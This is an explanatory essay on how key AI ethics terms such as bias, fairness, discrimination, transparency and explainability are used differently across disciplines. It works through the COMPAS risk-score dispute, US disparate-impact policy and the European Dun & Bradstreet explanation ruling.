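# Resolving ambiguity in the key concepts of AI ethics across disciplines

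## What the 2019 roadmap asked for and why shared words cause trouble

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how computer systems that make or inform decisions affect people, and how people ought to build and use such systems. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists all work on it, and officials, journalists and the wider public join the debate. They all use words such as "fairness", "bias", "transparency" and "privacy", but often mean different things by them. Even more technical words, such as "algorithm", have this problem.

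Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, present several accounts of the word "algorithm". For the computer scientist Donald Knuth, an algorithm is a procedure that takes inputs, produces outputs with a specified relation to them, and always stops after a finite number of steps. Each step must be exact, and basic enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. For the communications scholar Christian Sandvig, the word covers "the overall process" by which people use a computer to do something, including their decisions about what the machine should do and the way a company presents it to the public. As an example of such presentation, Sandvig (2015), in *The Google Algorithm as a Robotic Nose*, points to a Google cartoon that shows the company's algorithm as a robotic nose smelling web pages.

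Suppose two people argue over whether a program that scores arrested people for their risk of re-arrest is an "unfair algorithm". One inspects the scoring formula and finds that it applies the same rule to everybody. The other is thinking of the police records behind the scores, the judge who reads them and the weeks in jail that may follow. They could accept all of each other's findings and still disagree, because they mean different things by the phrase. Mulligan and colleagues observe that technologists often locate unfairness in the data or in society, and so treat the tool itself as neutral. The choice of meaning therefore partly determines who has to fix what.

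The term "AI" is also ambiguous. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) lists methods, single models, applications, research programmes, infrastructures and speculative future systems among its possible meanings. Speakers often switch between these meanings without saying so, which can make it unclear what people protesting against "AI" oppose.

### The roadmap and its diagnosis

In 2019 five researchers at the University of Cambridge put this kind of confusion at the top of a research agenda. They called their report, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a roadmap. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, commissioned it. The researchers' institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, says one aim of the roadmap was to inform the work programme of the Ada Lovelace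 Institute, which Nuffield had recently set up to see that data and AI serve people and society.

The 2019 roadmap is based on a review of more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents from several continents and some widely cited journalism. It also draws on three workshops, each with at least twenty experts, and a series of smaller discussions. This is a respectable base for a map of a young field, but all the academic literature was in English, which matters for the roadmap's discussion of other cultures.

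In the two years before the roadmap, companies, governments and professional bodies published similar lists of ethical principles. Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the roadmap, said in the Nuffield Foundation's launch statement, *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, that to a significant degree such principles "are just postponing" the ethical debate, because they are vague and conflict in practice. The roadmap therefore set three tasks. The first, concept building, was to find out how different groups use the central terms, then bridge the differences and, where possible, build consensus. The second was to resolve tensions between values, such as accuracy and equal treatment. The third was to gather better evidence on what the technology can do, how it affects people and what they want from it.

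Whittlestone and colleagues gave four reasons why the terms cause confusion. The first was overlap, where people use several words for roughly the same thing, or one word for several things. Their main example was "discrimination", which Barocas had examined in 2014 in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*. Regulators, journalists and advocates were all accusing data mining, the search for patterns in large bodies of data, of discriminating. Barocas found that they were using the word for at least three different complaints.

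One complaint concerns hidden intent. A lender could guess a customer's race from their taste in music and refuse a loan because of it, without ever asking about race. Another concerns error. Boston had a phone app that automatically reported potholes as people drove over them, but fewer people in poorer districts owned smartphones, so a city relying on the reports would have neglected the streets of people already worse off, even if nobody intended it. The remaining complaint concerns accuracy itself. An insurer that correctly infers who has unhealthy habits can divide customers so finely that the healthy no longer share risks with the sick.

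These problems call for different remedies and involve different principles. Better data would help with the potholes but make the insurance problem worse. Barocas traces the complaints about intent and error to procedural fairness (whether the rules and methods were proper) and the complaint about accuracy to distributive justice (who ends up with what). Barocas also discusses predictive policing, which does not fit neatly under any of the three headings because it begins as a rational use of data and ends up producing biased data. Patrols go to the districts with the most recorded crime, find more crime there because they are looking, and so confirm the prediction.

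The next source of confusion the roadmap identifies is differences between disciplines. A standard example is "bias", which may mean an unrepresentative sample to a statistician and prejudice to a lawyer. Researchers in different disciplines also want different things from a definition. Many machine learning researchers want mathematical precision, while qualitative social scientists would rather show the range of ways people understand the word. Philosophers look for the dilemmas a proposed definition runs into, and many lawyers want a definition that is good enough to settle practical problems. A definition that satisfies one group can therefore seem to another to miss the point, even when the groups understand each other.

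When engineers operationalise a concept, they turn it into something that people can measure or test, which always involves choices. Mulligan and colleagues mention an example from computing, where a "fair" division of a machine's resources often means equal portions. The portions could be equal for each program or for each user. Both rules are exact, but the word "fair" doesn't determine which one to use. If one user runs nine programs and another runs one, equal shares for each program give the busier user nine tenths of the machine, while equal shares for each user give both of them half.

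Something similar happens between neighbouring groups of AI researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how AI safety and AI ethics researchers both speak of "alignment", roughly the fit between a system's behaviour and human aims or values, but with different motives and a different scope in mind.

The roadmap's third reason is that cultures and "publics", the many groups that make up a society, differ. For example, some traditions value individual privacy much less than others do. A Western example comes from feminists of the 1960s and 1970s, who argued that "the personal is political", against an old habit of treating home life as outside politics. That habit had kept unpaid housework and childcare out of discussions of labour, and had left sexual harassment without a name. A debate on automation and "the future of work" can overlook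 the same issues. Whittlestone and colleagues warned against inferring a whole culture's attitudes from its philosophical classics, and called for surveys, interviews and anthropological studies. Their literature review was confined to English, so their remarks on cultural difference are best read as suggestions for further research.

Technical terms cause a further problem outside research. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) warns that journalists, policymakers and the public can easily take them in their everyday sense, and suggests plainer substitutes, such as "sentiment-conditioned response templates" for "empathic AI".

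The last source of confusion is complexity within a concept, which remains even when everyone shares a discipline and a language. The roadmap gives the example of an algorithm for healthcare decisions that has to be fair to all patients. In an invented case, a hospital with two equally large groups of patients must choose one of three programs. Under program A, 70 per cent of each group recover. Under program B, 72 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second recover, and under program C, 66 and 96 per cent do.

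People who understand these figures equally well can still disagree about which option is fair. An egalitarian picks A because the outcomes are equal. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off picks B because the less fortunate group does better there than under A or C, despite the gap between groups. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, picks C because its average is 81 per cent, compared with 78 and 70 for the others. Someone who thinks fairness depends on free choice cannot decide from these figures, because they do not show which patients fell ill through their own choices, or whether smoking and obesity count as choices.

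### Disputes about words and disputes about values

That last case differs in kind from the quarrel over the "unfair algorithm". Philosophers distinguish verbal disputes, which disappear once the parties say what they mean by a word, from substantive disputes, which are about facts or values and remain after the parties have done so. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes the classic example of a verbal dispute from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Drawing this distinction resolves the dispute. Viktoria Knoll gives a plainer case, in which two people only seem to disagree because they use "billion" differently.

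Real disputes are rarely so clear-cut, and many are partly verbal. Chalmers therefore proposes barring the disputed word to see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If the two people arguing over the risk scores stop saying "algorithm" and find that they agree about both the formula and the courts, their dispute was verbal. If they still disagree over whether the formula treats people properly, it was at least partly substantive.

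Some disagreements may remain even when the ambiguous word is removed. In the roadmap's hard case, libertarians prefer a conception of fairness based on choice, while social democrats prefer one based on distribution. They may well still disagree about whether a health service should give lower priority to patients whose illness follows from smoking, even if the question doesn't use the word "fair". Whittlestone and colleagues held that the two sides "fundamentally disagree about what justice requires us to prioritise", and that analysing the concept is unlikely to produce an answer both would accept. Analysis can usefully show them exactly where they disagree, but a decision will often need political institutions that people recognise as legitimate even when they dislike a particular result.

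Chalmers cautions that a dispute can be verbal and still have serious consequences, because laws and contracts are made of words. Whether the insurer's accurate sorting of customers counts as "discrimination" may determine whether anybody can sue. He also warns that the test can fail when a word expresses something so basic that no other words can express it. If a language's only moral term were "good", people forbidden to use it would still have moral disagreements but could no longer state them. Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare in a language like English, but banning "fair", "just" and "ought" all at once could create one.

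Some concepts seem to invite substantive disputes permanently. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) gave that name to concepts whose proper use is a matter of lasting and reasonable dispute. Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are the side that plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters with good reasons for their view. The concept of "champions" has four features that make this dispute possible. It expresses approval, it stands for something with several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as doing well. The rivals must also know that others contest their use of the word, and have some grasp of the others' reasons.

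Gallie saw the objection that the teams might just be playing different games under one name, so he added two conditions. All sides must look back to a common model whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to maintain or improve on what that model achieved. Without these conditions, the concept may be confused.

Social justice was one of Gallie's examples. In 1956, Gallie described one version in which people get what they have earned and another in which they cooperate to provide a decent life for everyone who takes part. These are close to the views of the roadmap's libertarians and social democrats. Gallie thought that any serious morality contains both, which suggests that they may conflict within a person as well as between parties.

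Mulligan and colleagues treat fairness as essentially contested. That label fits fairness reasonably well, but it does not fit every troublesome word in AI ethics. In statistics, a biased sample is one that does not match the population, and a better count can settle whether there is a mismatch. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the idea of essential contestedness to "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI as broadly capable as a person. The same system can pass or fail depending on how the judge operationalises the term. The paper finds several of Gallie's features of contested concepts in "intelligence" but leaves open whether the rival camps share a common model, which is the condition that separates a contested concept from a muddled one.

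Gallie hoped that knowing a concept is of this kind would improve the arguments about it, because each side would come to see its rivals as permanently useful critics. He also conceded that people who give up hope of persuading their opponents may turn to suppressing them.

### Three kinds of work and thirteen terms

Whittlestone and colleagues asked for three kinds of work. The first is mapping what a term means. Listing its possible meanings takes philosophy and sometimes mathematics, while finding out what different groups do mean by it takes fieldwork. The second is bridging those groups, because mapping helps only the people who read the results. They pointed to papers that lawyers and technical researchers had written together, and recommended joint workshops, translations of policy documents into and out of English, and conferences with delegates from many more countries.

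The next step is to build consensus or manage disagreement. Shared definitions need not replace those a discipline already uses, and only have to be "good enough for joint constructive action". Where even that is out of reach, the parties should at least have terms that stop them talking past one another. This aim is more cautious than the roadmap's summary, which refers to "resolving the ambiguity" in common terms. It is also easier to defend, because a libertarian and a social democrat can still want different health services after a definition has removed the ambiguity.

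The roadmap listed thirteen terms for this treatment and noted that there were others. Six of them form two clusters: bias, discrimination and fairness in one, and interpretability, explainability and transparency in the other. The remaining seven were accountability, privacy, solidarity, dignity, self-actualisation, empowerment and convenience. Most of the mapping done by 2019 covered the two clusters. Privacy and accountability had received some attention, and the rest much less. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of research on fitting AI systems to human values and social norms, found that papers still use "values", "safety" and "fairness" without making clear which concept they mean, how they measured it, or whose views they took as the standard.

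## Bias and fairness

Some discussions of AI define bias simply as unfair discrimination, as Whittlestone and colleagues noted. That definition treats two different problems as one. Suppose a company's managers made 10,000 hiring decisions and turned down women more often than equally qualified men. An engineer uses 1,000 of these decisions to train a program that will sort new applications. The sample matches the full record, with the same share of women and the same rejection rates, so it has no statistical bias, meaning no systematic gap between the sample and what it should represent. It does have social bias, which is prejudice against a group or a pattern that disadvantages it. A program that learns to copy the managers' decisions will also copy their prejudice, even if it is trained on all 10,000.

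In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction but point out that the two kinds of bias can overlap. The engineer's sample accurately represents what the managers decided. If the engineer treats it as a record of who would do the job well, it becomes a faulty measure, and the errors mostly affect women. Mitchell and colleagues count that kind of measurement error as statistical bias. So whether the sample is statistically biased depends on what the engineer uses it to estimate.

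They also describe the problem of missing outcomes. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A court can see which released defendants were rearrested, but not what the detained ones would have done if released. A model trained on people whose outcomes are known may be wrong about the rest.

Better measurement can reduce these errors, but it can't remove social bias. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect record of crime. It would be free of statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect unjust social conditions and choices about what to define as a crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the value judgement explicit by defining historical bias, another name for social bias, as a case where a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". Its example is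 the gap in average income between men and women. Statisticians can measure that gap, but they need an ethical argument to say that it should not exist or that a lender ought to ignore it.

### Research on "bias" that leaves the word undefined

Few researchers were making such arguments when *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of these papers, 16 per cent had only a vague motivation or none, and 32 per cent showed no apparent ethical concern, many of them focusing instead on how well the system performed.

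The papers used "racial bias" to mean several things. In some, software associated African American names with unpleasant words. In others, a filter for offensive posts gave worse scores to tweets written in African American English. The name associations concern how a system represents people, while the filter can penalise people for how they write, so a researcher could fix either problem without fixing the other.

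Researchers also often failed to measure the harms that motivated their work. Thirty papers, or 21 per cent, mentioned the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers would typically warn that stereotypes might one day affect CV filtering, then measure only the stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues asked future authors to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

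Later reviews suggest that this advice has had a limited effect. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 tests of bias in language models and found that the designers often left unstated or unclear what the tests were supposed to measure. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 of them (82 per cent) had no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 offered examples and 94 gave only a mathematical measure. Only three papers explicitly followed Blodgett and colleagues' call when defining the term.

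The figure of 82 per cent is somewhat harsh, because it includes work from before 2020 and because a formula can clearly describe what somebody measured. But a formula can't show that the measured difference is harmful. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a program that offers flu vaccines to older adults before younger ones. Its age bias is sensible because older people are at greater risk.

*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025), a much smaller review, is slightly more encouraging. It summarised 20 hand-picked papers from 2025, most of which tied cultural bias to something concrete, such as worse performance on non-Western material. Bhandari still faulted the field for saying too little about who suffers from such bias and how.

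### What fairness means in computing, law and philosophy

"Fairness" has the opposite problem, because each field has precise definitions and they differ. Computer scientists usually look for a property that they can calculate from a program's decisions. One approach, individual fairness, requires the program to treat similar people similarly, which means that somebody must first decide which similarities count. Another, group fairness, requires some statistic to match across groups, and researchers have proposed many such statistics:

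- Demographic parity requires the program to accept the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds requires that people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group.
- Predictive parity requires the program's predictions to be right equally often for each group.

None of these measures is enough by itself. Mulligan and colleagues imagine a model that accepts 80 per cent of men. Its designers could achieve demographic parity by accepting 80 per cent of women at random. Deleting race or sex from the data is not enough either, because other details, such as postcode, may reveal them. Mulligan and colleagues therefore recommend treating the measures as checks for particular kinds of unfairness rather than as definitions of fairness.

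United States law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group much more than others, without an adequate business reason. A lender that rejects applicants for being unmarried commits disparate treatment. One that scores applicants by postcode may cause disparate impact, because some ethnic groups are concentrated in certain areas. Due process, a procedural form of fairness, limits how governments make decisions about individuals. It can require officials to let people see the evidence against them and challenge mistakes, so using even an accurate score could violate due process if nobody can examine the score.

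In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under the usual test, a worker had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The Office wants to confine liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and would let employers defend a practice by showing that it is merely rational or helpful.

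Other parts of the government are also moving away from disparate impact rules. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department said it would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment rules, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

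Disparate impact remains part of the law, however. Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal a statute. The Office's opinion does not bind the courts either, so workers can still sue over the effects of a hiring program. The change matters more in schools, where the Education Department is removing provisions from its own regulations.

This dispute is partly about the scope of the word "discrimination". A program that rejects more Black applicants without anybody intending it has the same effects whether or not the government calls this discrimination. But the disagreement is also substantive. The Office objected that the guidelines had turned a guarantee of equal treatment into one of equal outcomes. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued that disparate-impact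 liability effectively makes companies take race into account. Mulligan and colleagues cite related work by computer scientists, which suggests that removing a disparity in impact may require treating the groups differently.

Philosophers ask what makes treatment or outcomes fair. The egalitarian, worst-off-first and choice-based views from the roadmap's healthcare case each need further decisions before anyone can implement them in software.

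An egalitarian has to say which groups should be equal. Suppose a program treats equal numbers of young and old patients in each of two regions, and in both regions 80 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the old recover. The overall recovery rate is 70 per cent in each region, so the program is equal by region but unequal by age. Someone who puts the worst-off first also has to say which groups to compare, since the worst-off region and the worst-off age group may need different programs. John Rawls's version of this view allows inequality only if it leaves the least advantaged better off than strict equality would.

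The choice-based view has to separate choice from luck, but Elizabeth Anderson has a more basic objection. She argues that political fairness should aim to end socially imposed oppression, not to cancel out all bad luck. On her view, a health service could ask whether its program keeps some group in an inferior position without deciding how far a smoker is to blame.

### The COMPAS dispute in numbers

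These differences became a public dispute in 2016. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores the risk that people who have been arrested will be arrested again. Many legislatures had turned to such tools hoping to reduce the effect of judges' prejudices. The news organisation ProPublica studied the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and found that, among people whom police did not arrest again within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a "high-risk" score. ProPublica called the tool unfair. Northpointe replied that it was fair because a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest whatever a person's race.

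Both sides could be right about the figures. Suppose, for example, that a tool flags 60 people in each of two groups as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 200 |
| Later re-arrested | 60 | 60 |
| Not re-arrested | 40 | 140 |
| Flagged, later re-arrested | 45 | 45 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 15 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 10.7% |

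A flag is right three times out of four in both groups, so a judge can read it the same way for each. But among people with no later arrest, the tool wrongly flags 15 out of 40 in group A and 15 out of 140 in group B. A person in group A who is not arrested later is therefore about three and a half times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B.

The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group with a later arrest, which is 60 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B. Since one flag in four is wrong, each group has one false flag for every three correct ones. The tool also catches the same share of later arrests in each group, 45 out of 60. In group A those false flags fall on a small number of people without a later arrest, and in group B on a much larger number. In general,

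false positive rate = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where c is the share of later arrests that the tool catches, p is the base rate and v is the share of flags that are right. For group A this gives 0.75 × 60/40 × 25/75, or 37.5 per cent. For group B it gives 0.75 × 30/70 × 25/75, or 10.7 per cent. If c and v are the same for both groups and p is not, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are never wrong, which has no false positives at all, and a useless one that catches nobody.

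Changing the tool to equalise the false positive rates makes it worse in another way. If its designers flagged more people in group B until the false positive rate there also reached 37.5 per cent, the tool would wrongly flag about 52 people. Even if it also flagged all 60 people in group B who were later arrested, only about 53 per cent of its flags in that group would be correct. The designers could instead flag fewer people in group A. But to match group B's false positive rate while keeping 75 per cent of flags correct, the tool could flag only about 13 of the 60 people in group A who were later arrested, instead of 45.

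ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed partly because they meant different things by "fair". ProPublica claimed that false positive rates differed by race, and Northpointe claimed that a given score meant the same risk for each race. These claims are compatible, and Mulligan and colleagues note that the two sides did not disagree about how the tool performed. They could have avoided much of the argument by saying which measure they meant.

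They would still have had to decide which measure matters more, and that disagreement is substantive. Defendants have an interest in not being wrongly labelled dangerous, and courts in having scores that judges can read consistently. Anyone who accepts the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer will worry especially about false positives. Equalising false positive rates may also mean setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, which brings back the legal objection to treating people differently by race. Fairness is an essentially contested concept, and no formula can settle which measure matters more.

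Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing. Northpointe's scores could then predict arrests accurately but still be misleading about behaviour. Better evidence could help show how much of the gap comes from policing, but it would not help decide whose errors matter most.

Both sides were also judging the tool separately from the people who use it. Mulligan and colleagues describe research by Angèle Christin, who found that some probation officers adjusted the information they entered until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. A fair formula would not guarantee fair decisions there. Courts also have options besides releasing or detaining people. For example, they can send reminders of court dates, which may reduce missed appearances without requiring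 a choice between the two measures of fairness.

### How engineers and social scientists use the word

The COMPAS dispute was between a news organisation and a company, but academic researchers are divided in a similar way. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences, including law, sociology and communication. All 45 reviews treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed. Nineteen also described it as a matter of fair process, and nineteen as a formal property of the system; some did both. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 articles presented fairness as shaped by history, power and structural inequality. Six connected it to law and institutional rules, and three to moral principles.

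Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to examine how fairness is measured in both literatures, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it did not fit the articles. Their example of what measurement can miss comes from Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers died after navigation software sent them through areas under militia control. Comparing outcomes across groups would not reveal that danger, because it comes from how the software interacts with the city's geography.

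The contrast is probably less sharp than these counts suggest. The study chose the human-science articles partly because they criticised engineers' approaches, so it was likely to find disagreement. It also compared reviews, which summarise a field, with individual articles, which often argue for a position. And the engineers know about some of the problems. The difficulty their reviews mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context.

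Part of the remaining difference comes from using "fair" in different senses. An engineer who calls a program fair because its error rates match, and a sociologist who calls it unfair because it strengthens an unjust institution, may agree about everything the program does. But seven of the human-science articles argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, should not exist. An engineer who wants to improve such a system disagrees with them about what to do, however each defines "fair".

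People who build AI systems often start without a settled definition of fairness. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, but as they talked they brought in data quality, sensitive characteristics and ethical responsibility. The confusion matters because a tool's flags can be equally accurate for two groups while false positives are more common in one of them, as with the invented tool above.

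Boufaied and colleagues discuss a vague sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. Taken literally, this might forbid a lender from considering income, which many people regard as a legitimate reason for a decision, so a developer would have to guess what the author meant. The interviews are too few to show how common such problems are, but they suggest that a clear definition would not be enough, because practitioners often give fairness lower priority than model performance, missing features and deadlines.

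## Transparency, explainability and privacy

People who call for "transparent" or "explainable" AI may mean any of three problems. A company may be keeping its system secret. The system may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it. Or someone may receive a decision that they cannot understand or contest. These problems often occur together, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others.

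A bank might use a program to decide who gets a loan and tell customers nothing about how it works. Publishing the program would end the secrecy, but if it is a neural network with millions of numerical settings, experts still could not follow it. Even if the bank switched to a short formula that any statistician could check, a rejected customer might not understand it or have anyone to appeal to. The bank can fix the secrecy by disclosing the program to the public, or at least to an inspector. To make the program easier for experts to follow, it can use a simpler model or provide tools that help them study a complicated one. The customer needs reasons in plain language and someone with the power to change the decision.

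The technical vocabulary mostly concerns complexity. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) calls a model "interpretable" if a person who knows enough about machine learning can in principle understand it. An example is logistic regression, which combines facts such as age and income by a known formula. For models that nobody can understand in this way, developers use separate methods to produce explanations. But *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that lay people may need an explanation even of a model that experts formally classify as interpretable.

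### The Dun & Bradstreet case

European judges had to consider both secrecy and intelligibility in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

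An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, so another court had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
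- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account.

The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court began with the word "meaningful" and compared the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful" and the Romanian one means "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these senses as complementary and considered them all. This resembles the mapping that the roadmap called for, except that a court can impose the result.

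The judges held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. They reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively use their GDPR rights to express a view on it and contest it. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Their press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the aim is to let people understand which of their data the company used and how.

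The expert wanted CK to be able to verify the company's account, while the judges concentrated on whether she could understand and challenge the decision. A plain explanation is better for understanding and challenging a decision, but it is also easier to fake. "Equal weighting" is plain, for example, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts. The Court of Justice therefore added that if the actual profiling differed from what the company told CK, the company must explain the difference.

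The judges also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The regulator or court can therefore check a formula that would have been of little use to CK, but this protects customers only if a dispute reaches that stage. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

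### Explanations from software

State and colleagues examined whether existing software could produce the kind of explanations the GDPR requires. They invented a case in which a bank uses an automated system to decide on loans, and showed several computer-generated explanations to specialists in AI and law. Nine people returned valid questionnaires, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

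One of the methods, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each piece of information. Suppose a program predicts on average that applicants have an 85 per cent chance of repaying, and the bank requires at least 80. For one applicant, SHAP might show that income added 3 percentage points, existing debts took away 12 and a short time in the current job took away 2, which gives 74 per cent. A contrastive explanation instead describes a similar applicant who would have got a different result. Here, the explanation might be that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €3,000 lower.

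The legal specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The participants' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The study is small and its participants were hand-picked, so it cannot show how often such explanations fail. It also did not test ordinary borrowers, but if legal specialists struggled with the explanations, borrowers probably would too.

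Better presentation would solve only part of the problem. Górski argues that the law should require both an account of how the program reached its result and a justification, meaning reasons that are acceptable under legal and social norms. Suppose a lender tells a 55-year-old that the program would have approved the same application from someone aged 50 or younger. This explanation is clear and may be accurate. The applicant cannot become younger, but could use it to argue that the lender discriminates by age. Whether the lender may consider age is a legal and moral question that cannot be settled by describing how the program works.

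### Two audiences in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for the organisations that use an AI system and the people it affects. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

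Article 86 applies only where other European law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not cover consumer credit, because a separate directive requires lenders to explain automated credit assessments. Article 86 could matter more when an official or manager relies on a program's output to make a decision, because the GDPR's right concerns fully automated decisions.

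The European Union delayed Article 13 in July 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for purposes such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case (2026) notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay affects only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

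The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not yet cover the system a person asks about. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start to apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their designs change significantly, although suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

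### Whether interpretability is the goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that what they ultimately want is to justify decisions, prevent discrimination or settle disagreements between a program and a human expert. They can often do these things in other ways. For example, an auditor can check whether a hiring program discriminates by examining its training data and comparing its results for different groups, without understanding its inner workings.

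One objection is that such tests may miss failures nobody thought to look for, and understanding a model can help people find them. Another is that an audit of groups does not help an individual. A credit program could be accurate overall but wrong about CK because it has an old address for her. She would need to know which facts counted against her, but not how every part of the program works. The Court of Justice similarly held that a formula alone would not help her contest the decision.

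In *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), Rune Nyrup, who co-wrote the roadmap, and Diana Robinson instead keep the word "explainability" but make it relative to an audience and a purpose, so anyone who calls a system explainable should say to whom and for what. They apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. An explanation that is good for the model's developer could be useless to a patient's family. A developer looking for errors may need to know which signals in the data the model relies on, while a family deciding about treatment may care more about how reliable the prediction is for a patient like theirs.

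These positions are closer than they look, because Krishnan and the two pragmatists all treat understanding a model as a means to something else. If they applied Chalmers's test by giving up the words "interpretable" and "explainable", they could probably agree on much of what the developer and the family need.

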